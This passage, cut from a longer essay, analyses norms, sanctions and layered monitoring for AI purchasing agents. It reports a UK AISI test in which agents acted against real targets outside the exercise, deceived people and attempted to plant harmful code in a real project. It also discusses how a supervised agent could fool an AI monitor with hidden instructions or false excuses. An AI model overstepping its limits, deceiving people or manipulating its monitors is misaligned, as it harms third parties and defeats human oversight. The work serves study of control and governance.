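3. The authority would prefer that there be no violations (¬V(¬x)).
4. Once it has recognised a violation, the authority wants to sanction the agent (V(¬x) → s).
5. The authority would otherwise prefer not to sanction (¬s).
6. The agent itself wants to avoid the sanction (¬s).

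For the firm's quote rule, *q* is an order above 1,000 euros, *x* is a second quote and *s* might be a week's suspension from buying. Clause 1 alone would only express a wish. Clauses 2 and 4 separate the judgement that the agent broke the rule from the penalty for it, so a manager who notices the missing quote may say nothing, and a manager who records the violation may still not penalise it. Clauses 3 and 5 stop the authority from finding violations everywhere and punishing at will, because a second quote would not protect the agent if the firm enjoyed suspending agents.

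All six clauses describe what the agent believes. An agent that has never received the quote rule, or has misread it, does not believe it has the obligation, so the threat of suspension can't influence what it does.

*Permission* is an exception to such a norm. The firm forbids purchases from unlisted suppliers, but it might allow them when no listed supplier can deliver within two weeks. In the formal definition, the authority has a further goal that the normally forbidden act *x* should not count as a violation when the condition *q* holds (q ∧ x → ¬V(x)). This conflicts with the older goal of treating every such purchase as a violation, and the permission takes effect only if the authority ranks the new goal higher. If a manager announces the exception but leaves the old rule ranked first in the checking software, the purchase still counts as a violation.

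Excusing a violation spares the agent the sanction but keeps the violation on record. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) describes a programming language in which a sanction rule can have its own condition, so that an agent that misses an obligation pays a fine unless it faces an emergency. Under a rule like this, the agent would keep its buying rights after the Sunday pump purchase, but the firm's records would still show a violation. A finance director who wants to hear about every order above 5,000 euros should prefer this conditional sanction to a permission, because a permitted purchase would not appear among the violations.

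### An agent that complies to avoid the sanction

In Example 5 of their paper, Boella and van der Torre show how the definition can lead an agent to comply when it has no wish to. Agent 1 is obliged to bring about a result *p*, and it can do so only by an action *x*. It would rather not do *x*, but its desire to avoid the sanction *s* is stronger.

Suppose the purchasing agent's maker built it to finish each order in as few steps as possible. The result *p* is a second quote on file, and the action *x* is asking another supplier for one, which takes an extra step. To decide whether to ask, the agent first predicts how the firm would respond if the quote were missing. The firm has three relevant goals: to have the quote on file, to recognise a missing quote as a violation, and to sanction any violation it recognises.

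| The firm's response to a missing quote | Goals left unfulfilled |
|---|---|
| do nothing | the quote; recognising the violation |
| recognise the violation only | the quote; sanctioning the violation |
| suspend the agent without recognising a violation | the quote; recognising the violation |
| recognise the violation and suspend the agent | the quote |

No response can produce the missing quote, but recognising the violation and suspending the agent fulfils the firm's other goals. The firm also desires to have no violations and to suspend nobody, but in this model it compares goals before desires. The agent can therefore expect a suspension. If the quote is on file, the goals about violations don't apply, and a suspension would frustrate the firm's desire not to sanction without achieving anything, so the firm would leave the agent alone.

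The agent now compares saving a step by skipping the quote with losing its buying rights for a week. It ranks avoiding the suspension above saving the step, so it asks for the quote. An agent with the opposite ranking would skip the quote and accept the suspension.

The result also depends on what the firm can observe. In this model, an authority that observes nothing keeps its initial beliefs. If the firm could see neither the request nor the quote, it would still believe the quote was missing and would suspend the agent whether or not the agent had asked for one. The agent would then have no reason to ask.

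Boella and van der Torre's agents rank outcomes without attaching amounts or probabilities to them. Yan and colleagues describe a framework in which agents also consider the probability that a violation will be detected. In the simplest case, an agent complies when b < πc, where *b* is the benefit of the violation, π the probability of detection and *c* the cost of the sanction. Suppose a bulk order above the limit saves 300 euros and the firm detects one such order in ten. The sanction must then exceed 300 / 0.1 = 3,000 euros for the agent to comply. If the firm detected half of these orders, a sanction above 600 euros would be enough.

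### Whether a sanction can motivate software

Clause 6, the agent's wish to avoid the sanction, is easy to write into a formal model, but it is harder to say whether a language model that buys toner has such a wish. *Specifying and Enforcing Norms in Artificial Institutions* (Fornara and Colombetti, 2008) says that using sanctions to deter agents assumes the agents can reason about them. It also lists purposes of sanctions that don't need this assumption, such as compensating those who suffered a loss, keeping an offender out of the system and repairing the damage.

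One example is a Dutch auction, in which the price falls until somebody bids. The auctioneer, a software agent, must lower the price when nobody has bid for a set time. If it doesn't, the system may announce the lower price itself and reduce the auctioneer's public reputation, and the auctioneer must pay a fine to clear its violation. Because the auctioneer has to pay the fine itself, somebody must also check that it does. Announcing the price restarts the auction even if no sanction influences the auctioneer. Revoking an agent's authority or expelling it from the system protects the other participants in the same way.

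Sanctions could arguably also deter a language model, since the formal definition doesn't require the agent to suffer. Boella and van der Torre appeal to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which explains a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. On this view, clause 6 is true of any agent that reliably acts to avoid the sanction. A language model chooses its next action based on the text it is given, which can include a warning that an order above the limit will end its buying rights. It has also learned from a great deal of human writing in which people avoid penalties.

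An experiment could show whether the threat of suspension deters a particular model. The experimenter would give the purchasing agent the same rule with and without the threat and count the violations. Fewer violations with the threat would not be enough to establish deterrence, because any extra sentence about the rule might make the model less likely to overlook it. The experimenter would also need runs with an equally prominent reminder that mentions no penalty. If violations fell as the stated penalty or the chance of detection rose, the model would be behaving like the agent in Example 5.

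The first argument against penalising the agent is that others bear the loss. During a week's suspension, the firm loses automated purchasing and the vendor loses some revenue, but it is hard to identify anything that the software loses. Unlike a person who has lost a driving licence and remembers why, the agent will have no record of the suspension unless it stores past sessions, and it will restart with the same model and instructions unless somebody changes them.

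Retraining does change the software, but it works differently from a threat. The agent in Example 5 asks for a second quote because it expects to be suspended otherwise, so it would stop asking if the firm abolished suspensions. A developer who trains a model to ask for second quotes tries to make asking its normal behaviour. This training doesn't require the model to predict a penalty, and if it works, the model will keep asking when there is none.

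For now, a firm should expect the operator, rather than the agent, to respond to a sanction. When a vendor loses a customer because its agent ignored a price limit, people at the vendor have a reason to rewrite the agent's instructions, add a guard or retrain the model. Clause 6 is plainly true of them. Sanctioning the operator is slower than deterring the agent itself, and it has little effect when the customer is small and the vendor has thousands of others. The firm can still write a threat into the agent's instructions, but it should measure the threat's effect before relying on it.

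### How well current agents keep rules

Sanctions matter less if agents follow most rules without them. Researchers often use the tau-bench family of tests to measure how well agents follow rules. In these tests, a language-model agent serves simulated customers under a written company policy. *CAST* (2026), a paper on training such agents, reports that the retail part of the original version has 500 customers, 1,000 orders and 115 tasks, such as cancellations, returns and address changes. The agent has 15 software tools, seven of which can change the shop's database. The airline part has 2,000 reservations and 13 tools, six of which can change data.

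A later version, tau2-bench, adds a telecom company, where the customer must carry out some of the steps. *PolicyGuide* divides its tasks into those where the policy requires the agent to refuse the customer's request and those where the agent must make the correct change. To pass, the agent must leave the database in the right final state and satisfy written statements about what should have happened. The refusals matter for delegation because a purchasing agent that buys well but gives in to persuasive salespeople has not stayed within its limits.

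An average pass rate can conceal how unreliable an agent is. The tests therefore also use a measure called pass^k, the probability that *k* separate attempts at the same task all succeed. If an agent makes *n* attempts and *c* of them succeed, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose *k* successes divided by the number of ways to choose any *k* attempts:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

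If an agent succeeds in six out of eight attempts, its estimated success rate for a single attempt is 75%. The estimated probability that four attempts all succeed is C(6, 4) / C(8, 4) = 15 / 70, or about 21%. The second figure matters more to a firm that places similar orders every week.

An agent can fail a task without breaking a rule, for example by forgetting to process a valid return. The final state of a database also may not show a violation. If the purchasing agent skips the second quote and happens to choose the cheaper supplier, the order looks the same as a compliant one. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) therefore compares tau2-bench's own scoring with language models' verdicts and with checks made when the agent changes data.

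These benchmarks give the agent a written policy, but a cybersecurity exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, left some limits unstated. Shivam (2026) reports in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* that AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models between 25 and 28 July 2026. The agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network, and they had access to the real internet. In 10 runs, an agent acted against real targets outside the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a real software project and deceived people in the process, but a human reviewer rejected the code.

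According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. The other six models did so in one of their 79 combined runs.

These figures do not show how often an ordinary business agent breaks its rules. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, with some safety filters disabled, to find out what they can do. Out-Law, a legal news service, also points out that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were not allowed to do on the internet, so it is uncertain whether they had the beliefs that make up an obligation under the formal definition. Still, a principal can't write down every prohibition, and few would think to tell a purchasing agent not to attack a supplier's website.

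AISI's follow-up makes it harder to blame the missing instructions alone. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise in simulation and found that the model's written reasoning often treated the people it was targeting as part of the simulation, without good grounds. The model also frequently went ahead in situations where its answer to a direct question was that doing so would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

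Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from one point in the original record to see how often it would make the same choice. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that it began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The replays start late in a run that had already gone wrong, so 83% is not the chance that a fresh run will end in an attack. The difference between the models is more informative because it suggests that training or design has a large effect in the same circumstances.

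For a principal, the gap between what the model answered and what it did matters more than the exact rates. A firm could ask its purchasing agent whether a 7,000-euro order would break the rules, receive the correct answer, and still find such an order in its accounts. To comply as in Example 5, an agent must know what the norm requires and give that knowledge enough weight when it acts.

### Building obedience to the law into the agent

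Norms from outside the firm also apply to its purchases. Suppose the manager tells the agent to agree with a competitor's agent that both will offer suppliers the same low price. The instruction comes from the principal and breaks none of the firm's three rules, so an agent that serves its principal perfectly would carry it out, even though doing so may break competition law.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to obey human laws. It focuses on agents that can do computer-based work as competently as human experts. People already use computers to commit crimes and cause other legal wrongs, so such agents will increasingly be able to do things that would be illegal if a person did them. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a shorter article on governments, argues that before officials entrust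 an agent with public power, they should verify that it obeys the law even when someone instructs it to break it. Officials who want to abuse their power usually need the cooperation of other people, some of whom may refuse. An agent that obeys every instruction would remove that obstacle.

In the full proposal, the law ranks above the principal's wishes. The agent would be a *legal actor*, with legal duties of its own, but would not have the full set of rights that comes with being a *legal person*. A court could then rule that the purchasing agent itself had broken competition law without having to recognise that it has a right to own property.

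One objection to the idea is that it adds little to making AI systems do what people want. In the discussion of *Law Following AI 1 Sequence Introduction and Structure*, an online essay, its author explained that the proposal covers a defined set of human rules and does not require an AI to follow every law. He also thought that most people would rather live among agents that keep the law scrupulously than among agents that ignore it. A commenter answered that if a law is obviously good in all circumstances, an AI that follows human preferences will keep it anyway. The price-fixing case counts against this answer, because the manager's preference is what leads the agent to break the law. An agent could avoid this by following the preferences of everybody affected, but it would then need a way to settle their disagreements, which is one of the things law provides.

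The more serious objection is that developers may not know how to build such an agent. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines the proposal's technical feasibility as well as its legal basis. A legislature can impose a duty on software without causing the software to perform it. The threat of punishment helps make people and companies comply, but it is doubtful that it does the same for a language model. The agent would have to follow the law because of how its developers trained it, but in the AISI experiments a model that could identify a serious harm to real people went on to cause it in the simulation.

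Legal duties are also often less definite than a price limit. Competition law has no list of forbidden messages for the purchasing agent to check, and two lawyers may disagree about whether a particular exchange with a competitor is an agreement on prices. The agent would be of little use to the firm if it refused whenever it had a doubt, but if it acted on any plausible defence, it could justify almost anything. Mythos 5 gave invalid reasons for treating its targets as simulated, which suggests that this second danger is real.

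The aim can still be a good one despite these difficulties, and a developer could start with a few clear prohibitions. But the difficulties affect how to verify the result. An exam on competition law would show only that the agent knows the law. To find out whether the agent obeys it, a tester has to give the agent an unlawful instruction, the means to carry it out and a reason to do so, and then watch what it does.

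## Delegating the monitoring and the sanctions as well

Somebody has to notice a missing quote before it can be penalized. Suppose the finance director gives this job to a second program, an audit agent, which inspects orders, records violations and suspends the purchasing agent's buying rights. The audit agent is then a *defender agent*, but it is also autonomous, so it can skip inspections, ignore a violation it has found, or suspend an agent that has kept every rule.

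### Norms for the defender

Boella and van der Torre designed their 2003 model for this situation. In the model, an authority watches the defenders. It can delegate monitoring and sanctioning if the agents under the norms predict what the defenders will do, and the defenders predict what the authority will do.

In the companion paper *Policy Management for Virtual Communities of Agents*, Boella and van der Torre apply the same framework to examples with three parties. A user wants a file. A provider controls the server that holds it and decides which downloads count as violations. A central authority sets policy for the community and can expel members. In the firm, the purchasing agent corresponds to the user, the audit agent to the provider and the finance director to the authority.

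The authority achieves little by ordering the provider to adopt a rule, because the provider could announce a prohibition and then let every download pass. The authority also can't look inside the provider to see what it intends. Boella and van der Torre therefore define the provider's duty by what it does about violations. Number the firm's parties 1 (purchasing agent), 2 (audit agent) and 3 (finance director), and let V₁₂(¬x) mean that party 2 counts the absence of *x* as a violation by party 1. If *x* is a second quote and *q* is an order above 1,000 euros, then

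O₂₃(O₁₂(x | q)) holds exactly when O₂₃(V₁₂(¬x) | q ∧ ¬x) holds.

The left side is the director's demand that the audit agent impose the quote rule. The right side is a demand that the audit agent record a violation whenever a large order lacks a second quote. If the audit agent lets such an order pass, the director can count that omission as a violation too, written V₂₃(¬V₁₂(¬x)). A board that watches the director would add another level in the same way.

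The authority can also require a defender to permit something, that is, not to count it as a violation. A user is *entitled* to a file if the authority requires the provider to permit the download, whatever the provider's own policy is.

Boella and van der Torre explain in prose that a defender should recognise violations and sanction them, but the formula in their definition includes only recognition. An audit agent that recorded every missing quote and never suspended anyone would satisfy it. A firm that wants the agent to suspend violators has to make that a separate duty.

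### How the agent predicts the defender

Suppose the purchasing agent is about to order goods for 2,000 euros and has one quote. Under the companion paper's model, it decides as follows:

1. It works out what would happen if it sent the order now.
2. It works out what the audit agent would see.
3. For each response open to the audit agent, such as doing nothing or suspending the purchasing agent, it works out how the finance director would react.
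4. It uses these reactions to identify the response that the audit agent would prefer.
5. It repeats these steps for the alternative of asking for a second quote, and chooses the decision whose outcome it ranks higher.

Game theorists call this method backward induction because it solves the last decision first. The director's decision is the easiest to predict, since nobody monitors him and his choice depends only on his own goals. Suppose he would treat a skipped suspension as a violation, and the audit agent prefers avoiding a violation to saving itself the work. The purchasing agent can then expect a suspension if it doesn't ask for the quote, so it asks, as in Example 5.

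In this example, the director's goals help determine what the purchasing agent does, although the two never deal with each other. This influence depends on the audit agent's ranking. If the audit agent ranked saving work above the director's verdict, it would let the order pass, and the purchasing agent, expecting this, would not ask for a quote.

Boella and van der Torre simplify the model by assuming that each party's reaction affects only the party directly below it. If the audit agent wrongly suspends the purchasing agent, the director can penalise the audit agent, but the suspension stands. A real firm would need an appeal procedure that can lift the suspension.

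### A provider that would rather accept a penalty

In Example 6 of the companion paper, a user is entitled to a file that the provider's own policy forbids it to download. The user wants the file more than it wants to avoid a sanction, so it downloads the file whether or not it will be punished. The provider must decide whether to punish the user.

The provider ranks avoiding damage to its system above staying out of trouble with the authority, and ranks both above enforcing its own policy. If it has no reason to fear the user, only the last two matter. Punishing the user would uphold the provider's policy, but the authority would count the punishment as a violation. The provider therefore does nothing, and the user keeps the file without a sanction.

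In a variant, the provider believes that the user is a hacker whose download will damage the system. Boella and van der Torre conclude that the provider now prefers to punish the user and let the authority treat the provider as a violator. They similarly note earlier in the paper that a provider may refuse access and accept a sanction, such as temporary exclusion from the community, because it fears an attack that would disable its service.

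The formal rules don't quite support this conclusion, because they make the damage follow from the download itself, and a punishment that comes afterwards can't prevent it. The argument works if the provider decides to refuse the user access before the download.

The choice also depends on what the provider believes about the user, which may be false. An audit agent that mistook a new supplier's website for a fraud would block the firm's orders just as it would for a real fraud. The authority would then penalize a defender that was trying to protect the system. A heavier penalty would make defenders give way more often, including when they are right about the danger.

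In *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre retell a story by the legal philosopher Eugenio Bulygin that shows why the authority's ruling alone can't settle the matter. A king called Rex permits hunting on Saturdays. His minister, who has no power to alter the king's permissions, then bans hunting for the whole week. The ban has no legal effect on Saturday. But a minister who held the only key to the forest could still keep the hunters out, just as a provider that controls its own server can block access the authority has permitted.

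### A provider that punishes against its own policy

Example 7 reverses the disagreement. The provider generally forbids a download but permits it in certain circumstances, while the authority requires the provider always to treat it as a violation. The user downloads the file under the provider's exception.

The provider prefers to honour its exception but ranks avoiding the authority's verdict higher, so it records a violation and sanctions the user. The prospect of the authority's reaction is enough to change the provider's decision, so the authority doesn't have to act.

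The user still has the file. As in Example 6, the threat didn't stop it because it preferred having the file to avoiding the sanction. The authority had perfect control over the defender, but the defender failed to control the user. A finance director who finds that his audit agent suspends every offender therefore can't conclude that the purchasing agent keeps the rules, and also has to check how often it breaks them.

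The user in Example 7 foresees the sanction, but a real user might not. Suppose a branch office announces that its purchasing agent may use unlisted suppliers in an emergency, while head office requires the audit agent to record every such purchase as a violation. If the purchasing agent relied on the announcement, it would lose its buying rights for doing what its own branch had allowed. Head office should make the branch withdraw the exception rather than leave the audit agent to override it.

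### How often somebody has to look

A ranking of outcomes isn't enough to calculate an inspection rate, so the following example uses invented amounts in euros. It assumes that each party compares its expected gains and losses, though in practice the purchasing agent's losses may fall on its vendor.

Suppose the purchasing agent gains 100 euros from a violation and loses 1,000 if caught. It complies if the probability of detection exceeds 100 / 1,000 = 10%. The audit agent saves 20 euros by skipping an inspection and loses 500 if the director finds out. It inspects if the probability *r* that he discovers a skipped inspection exceeds 20 / 500 = 4%.

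Delegated monitoring can be worthwhile at these rates. If the purchasing agent places 1,000 orders, the audit agent can inspect 120 of them (12%), and the director can re-examine six of those inspections (5%). The director looks at six orders instead of 1,000, and both agents have a reason to do their duty.

The saving requires that neither agent know in advance which cases somebody will check, since otherwise the purchasing agent could break the rule in the other 880 orders. It also depends on inspections finding the violations. If inspections detected only 60% of violations in the orders examined, the audit agent would have to inspect more than 10% / 0.6, or about 17%, of orders.

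The director also can't tell from a report of no violations whether the audit agent inspected the order, because an agent that never looked could file the same report. If the purchasing agent complies, nearly all honest reports will be of this kind. The director can re-examine some orders himself, or occasionally insert a fake order that contains a violation and see whether the audit agent reports it.

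A small change in how often the director checks inspections can greatly change how the agents below him behave. Suppose he becomes busy and re-examines only 3% of the inspections. Skipping an inspection now costs the audit agent an expected 15 euros and saves it 20, so it stops inspecting. Detection falls from 12% to zero, and the purchasing agent breaks the rule whenever it profits from doing so. Real people and programs would probably not all change their behavior at the same threshold, but the firm could still lose much of its control because the director skipped two or three re-examinations.

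### When the defender can be bought

The calculation so far assumes that the audit agent is tempted only to save work. But a purchasing agent facing a 1,000-euro penalty would pay a bribe of up to 1,000 euros to escape it. At a 4% chance of discovery, the audit agent's penalty *F* outweighs the largest possible bribe only if 0.04*F* > 1,000, so *F* must exceed 25,000 euros. The 500-euro penalty that was enough to prevent laziness would not deter the audit agent from taking a 1,000-euro bribe even if discovery were certain.

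Bribery also weakens the original deterrent. If the audit agent accepts 500 euros not to report a violation, the purchasing agent's expected cost at a 12% inspection rate is 60 euros, less than the 100 euros it gains from the violation.

The firm could respond by lowering the purchasing agent's penalty, because a smaller penalty is worth a smaller bribe. It would then have to inspect more orders:

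| Penalty for a violation | Detection must exceed | Largest bribe | Defender's penalty at 4% discovery must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50% | 200 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 25,000 |
| 5,000 | 2% | 5,000 | 125,000 |

When defenders are honest, combining severe penalties with rare inspections requires the fewest resources, but this arrangement is also the most vulnerable to dishonest defenders. Grossi and colleagues give another reason to avoid very high sanctions: an agent that has already incurred one has little reason to refrain from further violations.

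Standard tests of whether a set of rules is stable can miss this problem. Boella and van der Torre (2006), in *Norm Negotiation in Multiagent Systems*, discuss one such test from work on artificial social systems. Under this test, a law in a two-agent system is *quasi-stable* if neither agent can improve its guaranteed payoff by breaking the law while the other keeps it. An agent's guaranteed payoff is the worst result its choice could lead to.

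The firm's rules can hold when either agent deviates alone and still fail when the two cooperate. An honest audit agent makes violations unprofitable, and if the purchasing agent offers no bribes, the audit agent can gain no more than the 20 euros. But once the audit agent has caught a violation, a bribe of 500 euros saves the purchasing agent 500 and leaves the audit agent with 480 after the expected penalty. The director would have to test the agents together as well as separately. He could also assign inspections at random among defenders from different vendors, so that the purchasing agent can't predict which one to bribe, or reward an agent that reports an offer.

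### The authority that nobody watches

Backward induction starts from the last decision, which the authority makes in the companion paper. The authority has goals but no superior, so the model assumes that those goals include controlling the defenders. Grossi and colleagues describe how the same problem arises when a designer adds an enforcer to a system. Their enforcer can punish or reward an agent, and its duty is to punish violations and reward compliance. In each cell below, the first number is the agent's payoff and the second is the enforcer's.

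| | Enforcer neglects its duty | Enforcer does its duty |
|---|---|---|
| Agent violates the norm | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Agent complies | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The enforcer always does better by doing its duty, and the agent then does better by complying. The bottom-right cell is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, a combination in which neither party gains by changing its choice alone. This result depends on the enforcer's payoffs, which somebody has to arrange. If the enforcer received 0 whatever it did, the top-left cell, where the agent breaks the norm and the enforcer rewards it, would also be an equilibrium.

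Adding an enforcer therefore adds norms for the enforcer, which themselves need enforcement. Grossi and colleagues write this as

Implement(X) = Enforce(X \ Regiment(X)),

where X is a set of norms, Regiment(X) contains those that the system regiments or enforces automatically, and Enforce adds norms for whoever enforces the rest. The result is again a set of norms in need of implementation. The process ends only at a level where all the norms are regimented or automatically enforced.

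The firm could connect the audit agent's report directly to the payment account, so that the account locks as soon as the report contains a violation. The audit agent could then no longer record a violation and leave the purchasing agent unpunished. But it could still skip the inspection, and whoever maintains the connection could switch it off.

Control over definitions also gives the top of the hierarchy a great deal of power. Grossi and colleagues show that a designer who wants to punish an agent whatever it does can widen what counts as a violation. The enforcers need no changes, because their existing duties then apply to the new cases. If the director marked every purchase from a supplier he disliked as a violation, an audit agent would act against those purchases just by doing its duty.

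Chains of supervision often end with somebody who bears the losses. The firm's owner has a reason to care about fraudulent toner orders even if nobody threatens her with sanctions. This helps only where the interests of the person at the top match the purpose of the norms. If the director's bonus depends on low purchasing costs, he may welcome cheap toner from unlisted suppliers and re-examine fewer inspections than he should.

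### When a party predicts wrongly

The 2003 result requires each party to predict the next one correctly, which is demanding. The purchasing agent needs to know what the audit agent can see, its goals and its beliefs about the director. A mistake about any of these can change the purchasing agent's decision even if no other party has changed theirs.

Suppose the director raises his re-examination rate from 3% to 5% but tells no one. The audit agent still expects 3% and keeps skipping inspections until penalties lead it to revise its estimate. If he tells the audit agent but not the purchasing agent, the purchasing agent will keep breaking the rule and incur suspensions it didn't expect. Both agents respond to the rate they expect, so the director gains from publishing how often he checks, as long as he doesn't reveal which cases he will check.

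A wrong prediction can also make an agent too cautious. A purchasing agent that predicts the audit agent will suspend it on the slightest suspicion may pass over good offers from new suppliers. The firm would then pay higher prices, while its records showed perfect compliance.

### Enforcement by exclusion

Participants can also enforce norms without appointing a defender, by refusing to deal with anyone who breaks them. In the communities that Boella and van der Torre describe, a party can impose rules because others depend on something it controls. The authority controls membership, so it can expel members, and each provider also controls its own server and can turn users away.

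The threat of exclusion works only if the future business is worth more than the gain from cheating. Suppose, again for illustration, that a supplier earns 100 euros a month from a group of buyers, and each month there is a 95% chance that the trade will continue into the next. Permanent exclusion costs it 100 × (0.95 + 0.95² + …) = 100 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 1,900 euros. That is more than the 600 euros it could make by delivering refilled cartridges as new, so cheating does not pay. If only a quarter of its trade is with buyers who join the exclusion, it loses 475 euros, and cheating pays. Cheating also pays if the supplier can come back under a new name after three months, since it then loses only about 271 euros.

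Each buyer has a reason to leave the exclusion to the others, because a firm that refuses a cheap but dishonest supplier may pay more for its toner, while every buyer benefits when such suppliers are disciplined. This resembles the audit agent's incentive to skip an inspection, except that no authority penalises a buyer who keeps using the supplier.

Exclusion can also spread to honest agents. Suppose buyers and suppliers rate one another, and a group of dishonest agents joins the market. Honest agents refuse to deal with them, and the dishonest ones respond with bad ratings. Because of those ratings, other honest agents refuse to deal with the honest agents who received them, until hardly anyone trades. In *Defending Autonomous Agents Against Attacks in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kantert, Edenhofer and colleagues start from a breakdown of trust and describe a system in which an observer monitors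 the agents and a controller intervenes through norms. In their simulations, this control reduced the effect of disturbances on performance and helped the system recover faster.

The result supports keeping some overall supervision even where participants enforce most norms themselves. It is weaker evidence for the open web, where no one can observe every agent in a market as a simulation's designer can. Somebody also needs to monitor an observer and controller with that much influence.

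Who makes the norms and who enforces them are separate choices. Noriega, Chopra and colleagues (2013), in *Regulated MAS*, point out that regulation can work through a designated governor for each agent or through social control, and that its rules can come from a central authority or a democratic decision. For example, the suppliers in a market could vote on its rules and hire one enforcer, or the market's owner could write the rules and leave it to the participants to exclude those who break them.

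### AI systems that supervise AI agents

If the audit agent is itself a language model, it can easily inspect every order, so the 10% threshold is easy to reach. Its accuracy then matters more than how many orders it inspects. Suppose it punishes violations with probability π and compliant orders with probability φ. The purchasing agent complies if b < (π − φ)c, where *b* is the gain from a violation and *c* the penalty. With a gain of 100, a penalty of 1,000 and a 5% rate of wrongful punishment, π has to exceed 15% instead of 10%. If the audit agent punished compliant and non-compliant orders equally often, it would not deter violations, however often it punished.

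A second supervisor helps if it catches violations the first one misses. Suppose each misses 10% of violations. If their errors are independent, 1% of violations (0.1 × 0.1) get past both. If the second misses half of the violations the first one missed, 5% get past both. If they always miss the same ones, the second adds nothing. Two copies of one model with the same instructions may miss nearly all the same violations, particularly if the purchasing agent also runs on that model and misreads the quote rule in the same way. Using different models helps, but they may have learned similar mistakes from similar data, so the firm should measure how often they fail together.

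An agent can't bribe an AI supervisor with money, but it may be able to persuade it not to impose a suspension. The purchasing agent can put a false excuse or a hidden instruction to approve an order in the account that the supervisor reads. Writing such a message takes the agent almost no effort. Raising the supervisor's penalty for neglecting its duty doesn't help, because a supervisor that accepts the excuse won't detect that it is doing so. The director can reduce the risk by having the supervisor check payment records and suppliers' confirmations instead of relying on the agent's explanation, and by preventing the purchasing agent from changing the supervisor's instructions.

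A human who re-examines a sample provides a check that doesn't share the models' particular weaknesses. The earlier arithmetic suggests that the sample can be small, as long as the operator of the supervising system loses something when the human finds a lapse.

### Outside checks on developers

The companies that build AI agents also need someone to check them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, who are outsiders given a place inside the company to examine its work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment. Later that month, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that provides for an external auditor. Audits in Illinois are due to start in 2028.

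An evaluator in this position is a defender, and an embedded one can see more than an outsider who receives only finished reports. But if the developer chooses the evaluator, the party bound by the norms also controls the defender's rewards. Suppose an evaluation contract is worth 2 million euros a year, and a critical report lowers the chance of renewal by ten percentage points. The report costs the evaluator an expected 200,000 euros of next year's income. If an authority discovers 4% of lenient reports, the penalty for leniency must exceed 200,000 / 0.04 = 5 million euros to outweigh that loss. This pressure exists even if nobody offers a bribe. Longer contracts that the developer can't cancel would reduce it, as would having someone else choose and pay the evaluator.

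An evaluator that finds a violation may also be unable to sanction it. A company that ignored the accord's auditor would break a promise but no law, so pressure on it would have to come from publicity, customers or its own board. That pressure depends on the auditor being free to publish its findings.

A state that requires audits by law can penalise bad results and set conditions for who may carry out the audits. It then has to monitor the auditors too, for instance by having officials repeat a random sample of audits and penalise auditing firms whose reports missed what the officials found.

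## How the agent's compliance is checked

A *monitor* is whatever observes an agent's conduct and judges whether it followed a norm. Observable events must be enough to show whether the agent followed the norm, and the monitor must have access to those events. The finance director can check the limit of 5,000 euros per order because the payment records show the amount of every order. But he can't check "get good value" even with complete records. A more expensive printer may use less toner, and two experienced buyers looking at the same invoice can disagree about whether the printer was a good buy.

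### Norms that events can settle

*Monitoring norms*, a survey by Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith (2018), gives two reasons why a norm may be hard to check. It may refer to acts or conditions that the monitor can't observe, or checking it may take too much computation. For example, if a rule requires the agent to find the cheapest combination of suppliers and delivery dates for a whole year, the monitor would have to compare the agent's choice with an enormous number of alternatives.

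Norms about an agent's reasons are harder to check than norms about its acts. If the firm forbids the agent to let suppliers' gift vouchers influence it, an order placed with a supplier that offered a voucher doesn't show a violation, because that supplier may also have had the best price. The monitor would need access to the agent's internal workings, or to many similar decisions made with and without a voucher on offer.

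Even the price limit is not simple to check, because an agent can split a purchase into orders that each fall below it. The manager wanted to limit purchases, but the payment records list orders, so the monitor needs a counts-as rule that determines which orders make up one purchase. The rule could treat all orders for the same type of goods within 30 days as one purchase. This would catch orders split within that period, but it would also flag an agent that buys toner for 3,000 euros and three weeks later spends another 2,500 because a burst pipe has ruined the stock. An agent could still evade the rule by waiting 31 days before placing the second order.

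### What a monitor can be sure of

Monitors often observe only part of what happened. *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout, 2013) works out what can be concluded from such a monitor. It calls a complete course of events a *run*, written *r*, and treats a norm as the set of runs that comply with it. The monitor's observations don't always identify *r*, but leave a set of possible runs, m(r).

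- If every run in m(r) violates the norm, the monitor detects a violation.
- If every run in m(r) complies, it detects compliance.
- If m(r) contains runs of both kinds, it can't tell.

The monitor reports a violation only when every candidate run in m(r) is a violation, so it raises no false alarms as long as m(r) always includes the actual run. It can still miss violations. A faulty monitor, such as a scanner that reads 900 euros as 9,000, may exclude the actual run and report a violation by an agent that committed none.

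Suppose the 5,000-euro limit covers the price of the goods, the bank record gives only the total including delivery, and delivery costs up to 1,000 euros. An order with a total above 6,000 euros must have broken the limit, and one with a total of 5,000 or less must have kept it. Between those amounts, the monitor can't tell. Out of 1,000 orders, say 950 have totals up to 5,000 euros, 8 have totals above 6,000, and 42 lie in between, of which 12 break the limit. The firm can flag only the certain violations or all the possible ones:

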